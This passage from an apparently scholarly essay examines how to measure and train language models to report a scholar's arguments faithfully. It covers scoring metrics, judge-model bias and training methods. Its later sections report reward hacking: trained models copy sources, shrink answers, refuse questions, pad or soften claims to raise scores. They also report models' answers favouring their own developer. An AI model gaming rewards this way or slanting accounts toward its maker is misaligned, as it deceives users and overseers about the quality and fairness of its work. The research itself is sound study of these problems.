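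Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, therefore measure both precision and recall, their name for coverage, and report separately how often a claim contradicts the evidence. They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall, which holds for two of their three sets of questions. On one of those two, GPT-4o mini scored 33.4% for precision and 7.2% for recall. On the third set, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. All six are small or old by current standards.

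Their results also show how much precision scores depend on the source texts. GPT-4o mini scored only 13.3% on biographies, whereas Min and colleagues had measured 58.3% for the much older ChatGPT on the same 183 people. The gap is more likely due to the checking method than to the newer model being four times worse. Jafari and colleagues checked each claim against passages retrieved by a search, so a correct claim counted as unsupported if the search missed the right passage. Most of the failed claims had no support in the evidence, and far fewer contradicted it. Anyone measuring fidelity to Bender should give the scorer her complete texts rather than search results.

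Jafari and colleagues also weight facts by importance. A judge model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and the two ratings combine into a weight. Weighted coverage is the total weight of the reported facts divided by the total weight of all the facts. Suppose that "without reference to meaning" has a weight of 1 and the other three core claims have weights of 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5. A summary that omits only the claim about meaning has an unweighted coverage of 75% but a weighted coverage of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. For a scholar's work, specialists should set the weights in advance, because a judge model trained mostly on the popular version of the argument might give the parrot metaphor the highest weight.

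### Scoring the four paraphrases

The table scores the four constructed paraphrases of the parrot definition from the first section, which were faithful, misattributed, flattened and substituted.

| Version | Attributed claims | Precision | Coverage | Changed strength | Added premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| Misattributed | 4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
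| Flattened | 1 | 0/1 | 0/4 | 1/1 (stronger) | 0/1 |
| Substituted | 2 | 0/2 | 0/4 | 1/2 (weaker) | 1/2 |

The misattributed version scores zero throughout because it credits all four claims to the wrong paper. This is slightly harsh, because Bender and Koller did make a similar claim about meaning, which a lenient scorer might accept. A scorer who ignored the names would wrongly give this version full marks.

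The flattened version's only claim is a cruder form of the original. The substituted version has one softened claim and one invented remedy.

These two versions both score zero on precision and coverage, so to distinguish them the scorer also has to record where each version strengthens a claim and where it weakens one.

Substitution is even harder to see in a longer account. The most common overall score, F1, combines precision and coverage:

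F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

If the invented remedy is added to the faithful paraphrase, four of its five claims are correct and it reports every core claim, so precision is 0.8, coverage is 1 and F1 is 0.89. If the faithful paraphrase instead omits only the warning that output can mislead, precision is 1, coverage is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86. F1 therefore ranks the account that attributes an invented proposal to Bender above the one that is merely incomplete. The added-premise rate correctly favors the incomplete account, at 0/3 against 1/5.

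Splitting rules can also raise the score of a softened claim. "Captures only part of what words mean" could be split into two claims: that the model misses some meaning and that it captures some. The paper supports the first, because a system that misses all meaning also misses some. The substituted version's precision then rises from 0 to 1/3, though its wording is unchanged. Researchers should fix the splitting rules in advance and keep words such as "only", "some" and "never" with the claim they limit.

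### Who should judge the match

Someone still has to decide whether "haphazardly joins" means the same as "haphazardly stitching together". The author seems the obvious choice, especially when a model simulates her answer to a question she has never discussed in print.

A scholar's authority to judge accounts of her published texts is weaker than it looks. She may have revised her views, and may then judge an accurate account of the old view by the new one. Co-authors can also honestly disagree about what their paper means. In her 2026 update, Mitchell explained the parrot phrase partly as a way to resist the tendency to humanise AI. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* disputes this in a remark added after her post appeared, on the basis that the 2021 paper makes that argument in the paragraph after the definition and not in the phrase itself. Mitchell has more textual support than the remark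 allows, since the definition opens by contrasting what a language model is with how its output may seem. But her memory of what she meant can't settle a disagreement about a text. An author who rejects a claim about her paper should have to point to the line that rules it out, like any other judge.

Specialists have less at stake than the author and are available even when the author is dead. They still make mistakes, as when experts on Dennett mistook machine-written answers for his. At least two specialists should score each account separately so that researchers can report how often they agree. For a disputed author, the specialists should include both admirers and opponents.

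The specialists shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the account. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that raters had little preference between unlabelled human and machine text, and tested labels, some of them false, to see how far beliefs about authorship affected their judgement. Removing the label may not be enough, because according to *Represented but misread* (2026), research suggests that people who often use language models for their own writing can reliably recognise machine text, while others rely on poor clues such as first-person pronouns. Reducing every account to a plain list of claims before the specialists see it would remove most of the clues.

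### People who hold the view

The ideological Turing test uses judges who share the author's view. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it on Econlib (2011), in reply to a remark by Paul Krugman that liberals can explain what conservatives think but not the reverse. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to pass for a person. Caplan suggested that he join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

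Such a test can't replace checking the text, because a person can be confident of passing for a liberal and still drop a qualification when quoting one. A reader commenting below the post objected that Caplan had cut the opening words of Krugman's remark, "In my experience with these things", and so turned an impression into a universal claim.

Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried writing as a liberal soon afterwards. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he reports that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He says one reason is that they knew in advance who he was, so it wasn't a real Turing test. He also hadn't used much of the aggressive rhetoric that they may have expected from a liberal. A mild-mannered chatbot could also fail because of its tone, even if it got the argument right.

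For an individual author, the bigger problem is that a model can pass the test when it shouldn't. The judges share Bender's general outlook but not necessarily her argument. Many people who are sceptical of chatbots would accept the substituted paraphrase as their own opinion, and some might prefer it to hers. Caplan warned that the test works less well "for highly idiosyncratic views", and an original scholar's views usually are idiosyncratic. The test is better suited to checking whether a model can express the views of AI sceptics as a group. If a model passes it and still softens Bender's argument in ordinary answers, lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause.

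### Judge models

Only a judge model can score tens of thousands of claims cheaply. Ryu and colleagues tested whether eight leading models of 2025 agreed with human experts on whether a reviewer's criticism was misinformed. They agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models did clearly better judging each premise separately than judging a whole criticism at once, which is a good reason to have them check single claims.

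Judge models may also favour text that a model wrote. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two descriptions of the same product or scientific paper, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose between the two as if they described different items. The models mostly chose the item with the machine-written description.

In the version published in 2025, five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The result for scientific abstracts, which are closer to a summary of an argument, is less clear. In the 2024 version, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, 60% of the time. GPT-4 may have written good abstracts, and Laurito and colleagues call that experiment inconclusive. Their human judges were a small group of research assistants.

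Using a judge from a different company than the model under test may not reduce bias much, because models can share a preference for machine-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found such a shared preference when it reanalysed 21,828 choices from a published experiment in which the same five models both wrote and chose descriptions. Any additional preference for a model's own text was too small to detect. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was to every model, and for how much each judge favoured machine text in general, the estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

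Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he asks readers to bear this in mind. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer studies in his review disagree about self-preference. One tested 20 judges on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own and nine marked their own down. Another found that judges scored models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. Using a judge from another company is still worthwhile, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share.

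The order of the descriptions also affects a model's choice. In the runs that recorded order, a typical model decided about 40% of items by position, choosing the same position before and after the researchers swapped the descriptions. Anyone who asks a judge model which of two accounts is more faithful should ask twice, reversing the order, and count it as a tie if the model picks a different account the second time.

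The judge also can't reliably correct for its own taste. *Represented but misread* describes models as weak judges of whether a person or an AI wrote a text, with biases that lean in different directions for different models. One study that Żatuchin reviews found that models preferred their own passages when the prompt was about style but not when it was about facts. It's therefore better to give the judge model one claim and the relevant page of the 2021 paper, and have it quote the line that supports the claim, than to have it rate two essays, where taste has more influence. Specialists can then check a random sample of its decisions.

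### Comparing critics of AI with other critics

A low score for Bender wouldn't show that models treat critics of AI unfairly, because they might score just as badly on critics of anything else, or do badly on her for reasons unrelated to her opinions. Comparing her with a supporter of AI doesn't solve this, since models seem to soften criticism of all kinds.

The comparison therefore needs four groups, for example critics and supporters of AI and critics and supporters of nuclear power. Researchers would match the authors for fame, race and gender, as in AttriBench, and for how much each had published. Matching for fame is important because Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision in biographies fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for those mentioned least.

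If F is the average score of a group on one measure, such as precision, then the difference-in-differences is

D = (F for AI critics − F for AI supporters) − (F for nuclear critics − F for nuclear supporters)

The first bracket is the gap between critics and supporters of AI. Subtracting the second bracket removes any part of that gap that affects critics of technology in general. The numbers below are invented.

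| Average precision (invented) | Critics | Supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 70% | 82% | −12 points |
| Nuclear power | 76% | 81% | −5 points |

D is −12 − (−5), or −7 points. In this example, models represent critics of both technologies less precisely than supporters, but the gap is seven points wider for AI than for nuclear power. Looking only at the AI row would have put the disadvantage for critics of AI at 12 points, and comparing only the two groups of critics would have put it at 6.

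A difference of seven points might still be due to chance. If precision varies between authors in each group with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each group has 40 authors, the standard error of each average is 15/√40, or about 2.4 points. D combines four independent averages, so its standard error is twice (√4) as large, about 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −16 to +2, which includes zero. With 160 authors in each group, it would run from about −12 to −2. Close matching could reduce the number needed, but a convincing study would still need many more than the ten or so critics whom journalists usually call.

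Asking about the same 40 authors thousands of times wouldn't solve the problem, because more answers don't average out the differences between authors. For example, in the data on AI–AI bias, the models' preference for their own text looked highly significant when Żatuchin treated each choice as independent, but when he used each pairing of writer and judge as the unit of analysis, he found that it could easily be chance.

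Researchers should calculate D for every measure and count softened and strengthened claims separately, because models might exaggerate nuclear critics' claims as often as they soften AI critics' claims, which would leave precision the same for both groups. Researchers should also run the whole test twice, once with the model working from recall and once with the author's text supplied, to help separate the model's bias from misreadings it copied from other sources.

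A judge model could distort D even though models wrote all the accounts. A general preference for machine-written text should affect all four groups about equally and cancel out, but a bias about AI as a subject wouldn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models soften 20% of claims in every group, so the true D is zero. If the judge model misses half of the softened claims about AI critics and none of the others, it reports 10% for AI critics and 20% for everyone else. D is then −10 points, which falsely suggests that models soften AI critics' claims less than other critics'. Specialists should therefore check samples from all four groups.

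The calculation assumes that, without any bias about AI, the gap between critics and supporters would be the same for AI and nuclear power. That could easily be false, because more of what AI sceptics said is now out of date, journalists may caricature them more often, and some of them reject the ordinary vocabulary of their field. Comparing several technologies would help, especially one whose sceptics also made predictions that turned out wrong, such as the early internet. If models represented AI critics less faithfully than critics of nuclear power but no less faithfully than sceptics of the internet, outdated claims would be a more likely explanation than bias.

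### Swapping the technology

Another version of the test removes most differences between authors by changing only the technology in a passage. For example, researchers could start with the invented sentence "Companies sell AI as inevitable, while the people who do its dirtiest work see none of the profit" and replace "AI" with "nuclear power". They would then give each version to a model in a separate conversation, without naming an author, and ask for a summary. *Value Leakage* similarly changed only the company tagged in Marcus's post. If, to use invented numbers again, the model softened 18 of 100 passages about AI and 11 of the same 100 about nuclear power, neither fame nor writing style could explain the 7-point difference.

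A difference between technologies could, however, come from the change of word. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political questions and found that replacing one side's preferred term with the other's moved their stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The replacement reversed the side they supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 4.2% for closed ones. The study measured the models' own opinions, not their summaries, but it suggests that a name can affect the result independently of what it refers to. Researchers should therefore use several names for each technology, such as "AI", "language models" and "text generators", and check that the difference between technologies is larger than the differences between names for the same one.

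Many passages won't make sense after the swap. The parrot definition can't apply to a power station, so this version can only test general criticism of companies, labour or hype. A passage that still makes sense may be true of one technology and false of the other, and a model might soften the false version to correct it. The test also can't measure recall, because no author published the altered passages. A model might also recognise the original and summarise what it remembers of the author instead of the altered text.

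## How models are instructed and trained to represent people

Companies that make chatbots publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both contain rules that affect how a model should answer a question like "What does Bender think of chatbots?"

### The written rules

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as steering. If a model tried to protect the AI industry by leaving out Bender's objections to exploitative labour, it would break this rule. In one example, a user asks for a critique of OpenAI for not making all its models open source. The model should write the critique, and refusing because OpenAI made the model counts as a violation. However, the example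 concerns willingness to write criticism, not accuracy in reporting a particular critic's arguments.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later revisions. The December 2025 revision mostly concerned teenagers. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Neither summary mentions a change to the rule on viewpoints. The clarification about premises matters for scholars because users often build a mistake into the question, for example by asking why Bender supported the 2023 pause letter.

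Anthropic published the current form of its constitution in January 2026. As Betley and colleagues quote it, the company doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". Yet Betley and colleagues found that Claude's answers were biased towards Anthropic. They suggest that other passages may contribute, because a model could absorb a preference for the company from remarks such as the one that Claude is "central to Anthropic's commercial success". OpenAI's document also discusses the company's interests, but rules out treating its revenue as a goal in itself. The suggested explanation is only a hypothesis, and the companies' training methods probably differ in many other ways.

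Another of OpenAI's rules could lead a model to replace a scholar's argument with a different one. On topics with several perspectives, a model should "present the strongest arguments for each position" and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. This rule is sensible when a user asks whether language models understand language. But if the user asks what Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021, the strongest argument for their position may be one they never made. Proportional attention doesn't suit this question either, because the user needs a full account of the scholars' view even if it is unpopular.

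A slightly safer rule is to require a model to state a position in terms its holders would accept, as in the ideological Turing test. A crude caricature would fail this test, but an improved version of the argument could still pass.

OpenAI's rule against lying partly resolves the conflict. It covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, such as the fact that Bender never made an argument attributed to her. But a model may improve an argument without registering the change anywhere in its reasoning, in which case it isn't deliberately withholding anything.

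A more specific rule would help. When a user asks what an author argued, the model should report that argument and put any improvement in a separate sentence labelled as its own. This proposed rule fits the standard in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says a reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking a rule. Two readers with the author's text at hand could usually agree on whether an answer broke the proposed rule.

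### From a document to training data

A developer can put such a document in the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, thinks a more important use is creating and grading training data. He was speaking for himself, in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026. OpenAI similarly intended its first draft, *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), partly as guidelines for the people who train models from human feedback.

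Anthropic reports that Claude uses the constitution to write conversations where it might be relevant, write responses that fit the document's values, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train future models on this data.

In a constructed example, Claude might write the question "What did Bender and her co-authors mean by a stochastic parrot?" and two answers. One is the faithful paraphrase from the first section, and the other is the substituted version, in which models capture "only part" of meaning. A grading model ranks the two answers, and training makes answers like the higher-ranked one more likely.

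This could most easily go wrong in the ranking. A grader without the 2021 paper has to rely on what it learned in training, and if it learned the same popular misreading as the model being trained, it will reward that misreading. A grader instructed to prefer the strongest argument might also choose the substituted answer. Giving the grader the paper would fix much of this. Anthropic's announcement isn't detailed enough to show whether the company gives its graders such texts.

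Carlsmith also defends the constitution's preference for judgement over strict rules. He argues that turning a subtle human practice into rules tends to lose some of what people understand intuitively, and that a model made to follow such rules can behave worse than one relying on its own grasp of the practice. This is a good argument for leaving charity to judgement, since nobody could list every case in which an odd sentence deserves a sensible reading. The argument is weaker for attribution, because whether the word "complete" appears in the author's sentence is not a subtle question, and Anthropic grants that specific rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test.

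Both companies admit that their models don't fully match the documents. OpenAI says this may happen because training lags behind a revision, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour or misses unusual situations, or because a model gives the right answers in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. The company now tests its models on a small number of representative scenarios for the document's rules, and reports broad improvement over time. The overall compliance score could rise without models representing scholars more faithfully if few of the scenarios involve them.

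### Supplying the text and checking the quotations

Retrieval, in which a search tool supplies the text, needs no change to the model, and products with web search already use it. To report one author's views, a developer could limit the search to her own works, labeled by date, which would exclude writing by critics such as Gyges. This mainly addresses misattribution and misreadings learned in training.

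Retrieval doesn't ensure that the model sticks to the passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, had four small models answer questions from passages they were given. Before any extra training, between 2% and 40% of the sentences the models wrote in their own words had no support in the passages, depending on the model and the set of questions. Retrieval can also mislead by leaving out relevant text. A tool that returns only the page containing the word "parrot" will miss the footnote about steering, so the model can't include that qualification in its answer.

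A second safeguard is an ordinary program that searches the source for an exact match to every string in quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing and the shape of the quotation marks. If it finds no match, it can block the answer or have the model try again. This would have caught Rosenbaum's invented quotations, provided the program had the books, and the altered wording in many of GPT-5.4's quotations from parents.

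But a model can pass the check without being faithful. It can remove the quotation marks and keep the invented words, as the Delaware lawyers did. It can also put a genuine fragment in a false sentence. The words "reference to meaning" appear in the 2021 definition, so the program would accept the false sentence 'Bender and her co-authors say that language models work with "reference to meaning"'. Showing the reader the whole original sentence beside each quotation would expose the misrepresentation. The program also can't detect when a genuine quotation fails to support the claim next to it, which was the much more common failure in the test on clinical claims.

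### Training on examples and rankings

Fine-tuning could improve the accounts a model gives of authors' views from recall. A developer would collect questions about authors, have specialists check an account of each author's view against the texts, and train the model on the checked accounts. This would target flattening, because the checked accounts would keep the qualifications that popular versions drop.

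The earlier experiments give only modest reason to think fine-tuning will help. Fine-tuning on Dennett's own works produced answers that were often mistaken for his but didn't reliably state his views, and fine-tuning on philosophers' survey answers made the simulated philosophers more alike on many questions. Neither experiment used checked accounts of what an author had argued, so training on such accounts might work better.

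Fine-tuning on examples gives a model no score to exploit, but the model can still learn the form of a good account without knowing the scholar's work. If every example contains a date, a scope and a careful qualification, the model may produce all three for an author it knows nothing about. The examples should include some obscure authors for whom the correct response is to admit ignorance.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers to imitate. A person or program ranks two accounts, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Pham and colleagues tested a common method, direct preference optimization, with an automatic checker doing the ranking. After training, the model copied more from its source passages and wrote shorter answers. Even when the two answers in each training pair contained about the same amount of copied text,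 training still increased copying somewhat.

Authors or specialists could do the ranking instead, which should help catch softened claims that an automatic checker misses. But an author has reasons to prefer an unfaithful account. If Bender ranked an account that fixed a weak point in her argument above one that reported it as written, training on her choice would teach the model to replace her argument with a stronger one. Asking her to mark the line in her paper that supports each claim before she ranks the accounts would make this less likely.

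### Rewards that pay for copying

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Rewarding fidelity could in principle address every distortion that the scoring rule can detect. But the model may learn to raise its score without becoming more faithful, which researchers call reward hacking.

The obvious reward is the share of sentences in an answer that the source supports. Pham and colleagues show why this favours copying. Let *a* be the share of the model's own sentences that the source supports, *c* the same share for copied sentences, and ρ the proportion of sentences that are copied. Then

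Reward = a + ρ(c − a)

In one set of answers labelled by people, 12.2% of the models' own sentences lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences, so *a* is 0.878 and *c* is 0.981. An answer with 20% copied sentences would score 0.90 on average and one with 80% would score 0.96, even though the model's own writing is equally reliable in both.

The table shows what happened when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B, a small model from Alibaba, on this reward. The second column is the reward, and the last column shows how often the answer contained the short facts a good answer needed.

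| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied | Average length | Refusals | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same, kept close to the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |
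| Preference training | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 words | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Every method raised the share of supported sentences but made the answers less informative. With the plain reward, the model nearly stopped writing. With a penalty for copying, it stopped copying but refused most questions, and 67.4% of its sentences were uninformative, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

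GRPO, the standard training algorithm, causes part of the problem because it rewards whole answers. It samples several answers to a question and makes every sentence in an above-average answer more likely, including copied and empty ones. Counting only sentences whose probability changed, GRPO raised the probability of 75.5% of those that were well supported and in the model's own words, but also 72.0% of the copied ones.

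The researchers' solution, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately:

Credit = (1 if not copied, otherwise 0) × (1 if the question alone doesn't support it, otherwise 0) × support from the source

The last factor runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the checker's confidence. Because the factors multiply, failing any test reduces the credit to zero. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question. In the paper's example, an answer contains one copied sentence, one empty sentence and one supported sentence in the model's own words. GRPO makes all three more likely, while the new method makes only the third more likely and the other two less likely.

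Across four models and five sets of questions, training typically cut the error rate of the models' sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported sentences by 46%. Two judge models compared whole answers and rated those from the trained and untrained models about equal overall. The models tested were small and answered mainly factual questions, and the method might work less well on a philosopher's argument.

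The rule against copying also needs an exception for accounts of a scholar, because an exact quotation is often the best evidence of what she wrote. A sensible version would allow text in quotation marks if it exactly matches the source, and give credit only for the explanation around it. A model would then get no credit for an answer made up entirely of quotations, but it would not be penalized for quoting a definition.

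### Rewards that pay for hedging and padding

A support test has a more serious flaw for this purpose, because a strong claim also supports weaker ones. Suppose a model writes that language models "often" work without reference to meaning. The 2021 paper's claim that they always do supports this sentence. The sentence is neither copied nor empty, so Authored-Sentence Credit could give it full marks. A checker can also be surest of weak claims, so training might push the model to soften every claim.

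A proposed remedy, which Pham and colleagues did not test, is to check that the model's claim follows from the author's text and that each of the author's core claims follows from the model's account. If the author wrote "always" and the model writes "often", the model's account passes the first check but fails the second, because "often" doesn't imply "always".

The scorer also has to check whether a hedge expresses the model's uncertainty or the scholar's. "Bender may have argued that language models work without reference to meaning" expresses a model's doubt about its memory. "Bender argued that language models may work without reference to meaning" attributes to her a doubt she didn't express. Only the second misstates her view, but a reward that penalized only exaggeration would encourage both.

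Models can also game a reward for factual accuracy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model on factual precision alone. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers beat the original's only 43.5% of the time. Rewarding detail as well lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. A model describing Bender's argument could similarly pad its account with her university, co-authors and awards. Combining precision with a reward for relevance raised precision by 23.1 points and the win rate to 54.4%.

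Rewarding coverage alone has the opposite weakness, since an answer can include every required point and still contain a lot of poor material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) makes this point and uses a reward that combines precision with coverage, weighted by importance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance and penalises excessive length. A list of an author's claims could serve as such a checklist.

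A training reward can also flatten how a model represents a person. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to summarise users of an online service. One version of the reward depended on how confidently another model could predict a person's behaviour from the summary. The summaries came to focus on the person's activities and included little from other sources, because subtler information hardly changed the predictions. A model trained to summarise Bender so that a reader could guess her opinions might similarly reduce her views to "sceptical of AI". That label predicts many of her answers, so including her distinction between steering a system and giving it an intention would add little to the reward.

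### A bias that no single answer shows

A reward that scores each answer separately can't detect unfairness that lies in the difference between two answers. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a model gives 5 out of 5 to a proof of the Pythagorean theorem submitted under the name Mike, but 4.5 to the same proof under the name Maria. OpenAI counts this as a violation, but a grader who saw only Maria's score could easily find it reasonable.

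Betley and colleagues argue that value leakage is hard to remove by reinforcement learning because many of their questions have no single correct answer and bias is a property of many answers taken together. In their job-offer experiment, a judge scored Claude Fable 5's summaries of a paper on reshaping one's work, with higher scores for summaries that favoured leaving the current job. One summary scored 20 and another 75. Either could be fair, and only the averages showed that the way the model summarised the paper depended partly on which company had made the offer.

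A grader can check a summary of an author's argument against her paper, and penalise it for leaving out a core claim or adding a qualifier such as "often" that the paper doesn't use, without seeing another answer. It is harder to check how the model selects among accurate statements, including which critics it mentions, which of their papers it cites, and whether it puts the objections first or last.

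Scoring answers in pairs would show whether a model softens criticism of one company more than another. A developer could prepare two versions of a critical passage, one about Anthropic and one about OpenAI. The model would summarise each version several times, and a judge would rate how strong the criticism sounded from 0 to 100. Suppose the Anthropic summaries averaged 53 and the OpenAI summaries averaged 60 (these numbers are invented). Training would then make the mildest Anthropic summaries and the harshest OpenAI summaries less likely, even if a grader would have accepted each one on its own.

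Detecting a small bias would take many answers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages of eight summaries each has a standard error of 15 × √(2/8), or 7.5 points, which is larger than the bias. Even an unbiased model would show a gap of about 6 points on average by chance. Penalizing every gap would therefore penalize ordinary variation, and the model could avoid the penalty by making all its summaries alike. Averaging the signed gaps over many passages would let the chance differences cancel out.

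A model could also close the gap by softening both versions equally. Pair scoring would therefore have to supplement a fidelity reward, so that the author's text determined how strong the summaries should be. As with swapped technologies, an accusation may also be true of one company and false of the other.

Hiding the name is simpler where possible. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues had coding agents pick the best of four answers in a file that labelled each answer with the model that had supposedly written it. One model had written all four, but both agents preferred answers with certain labels. Telling the agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex, while telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. A developer could likewise delete company names from an article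 before a model summarises it and restore them afterwards.

Betley and colleagues also point to counterfactual simulation training, which rewards a model when its reasoning lets another model predict its answers to altered prompts. Those predictions would presumably be less accurate if the reasoning concealed the influence of a company's name. The method would encourage the model to disclose its bias but might leave the bias unchanged. It is unknown whether training against one form of value leakage would reduce the others.

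### Habits that need no retraining

A developer or user can ask for better labelling through instructions alone. The instructions should name the specific behaviour wanted, because general appeals are unreliable. In one experiment, a request for accuracy made most models generalise more.

The most useful label tells the reader whether a claim comes from a supplied text or from memory. For instance, in a constructed example, a model might write: "The 2021 paper you supplied says that a language model works without reference to meaning. From memory, Bender later said that 'parrot' was not the ideal noun, but I have no text here to check that against." The reader then knows which claim to verify. Since a model can cite a document it didn't use, the surrounding software should confirm any label that points to a supplied text by linking it to the exact passage. The software can at least ensure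 that no answer cites a text as supplied when nobody supplied it.

Every claim should also have a date, preferably the date the author made it rather than the date of the page where the model found it. If the model improves an argument, it should label the improved version as its own before presenting it, because someone who copies the paragraph may leave out a note at the end.

Admitting ignorance is the hardest habit. OpenAI illustrates it with hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from text and that nobody can work out by intuition. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may give it and add that it is recalling it. For the hash of "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash is still a violation, even after "I believe it's". The parrot definition is like the hash of "hello", while a sentence by a little-known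 medieval historian is like the hash of "gremlin".

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. If the five are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and *p* is the model's chance of being right, a confident answer scores 4*p* on average, a hedged one 1 + 2*p*, and no answer 2. With these values, a confident answer is best when *p* is above 50% and no answer is best when it is below, so hedging never scores higher than both alternatives.

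If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of scoring 0, a confident answer averages 8p − 4 points, where p is the probability that it is correct. The model then does best to decline when p is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. A heavy penalty for confident errors makes honest hedging worthwhile, but a model that hedges everything still scores lower than it could on what it knows well.

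For an obscure author, a good answer may be only two sentences long: "I recognise the name but don't know her work well enough to report her argument. If you can supply a paper, I'll summarise it." Recognising a name can lead a model to say more than this, so the instruction should require it to recall a particular work and claim before describing anyone's view.
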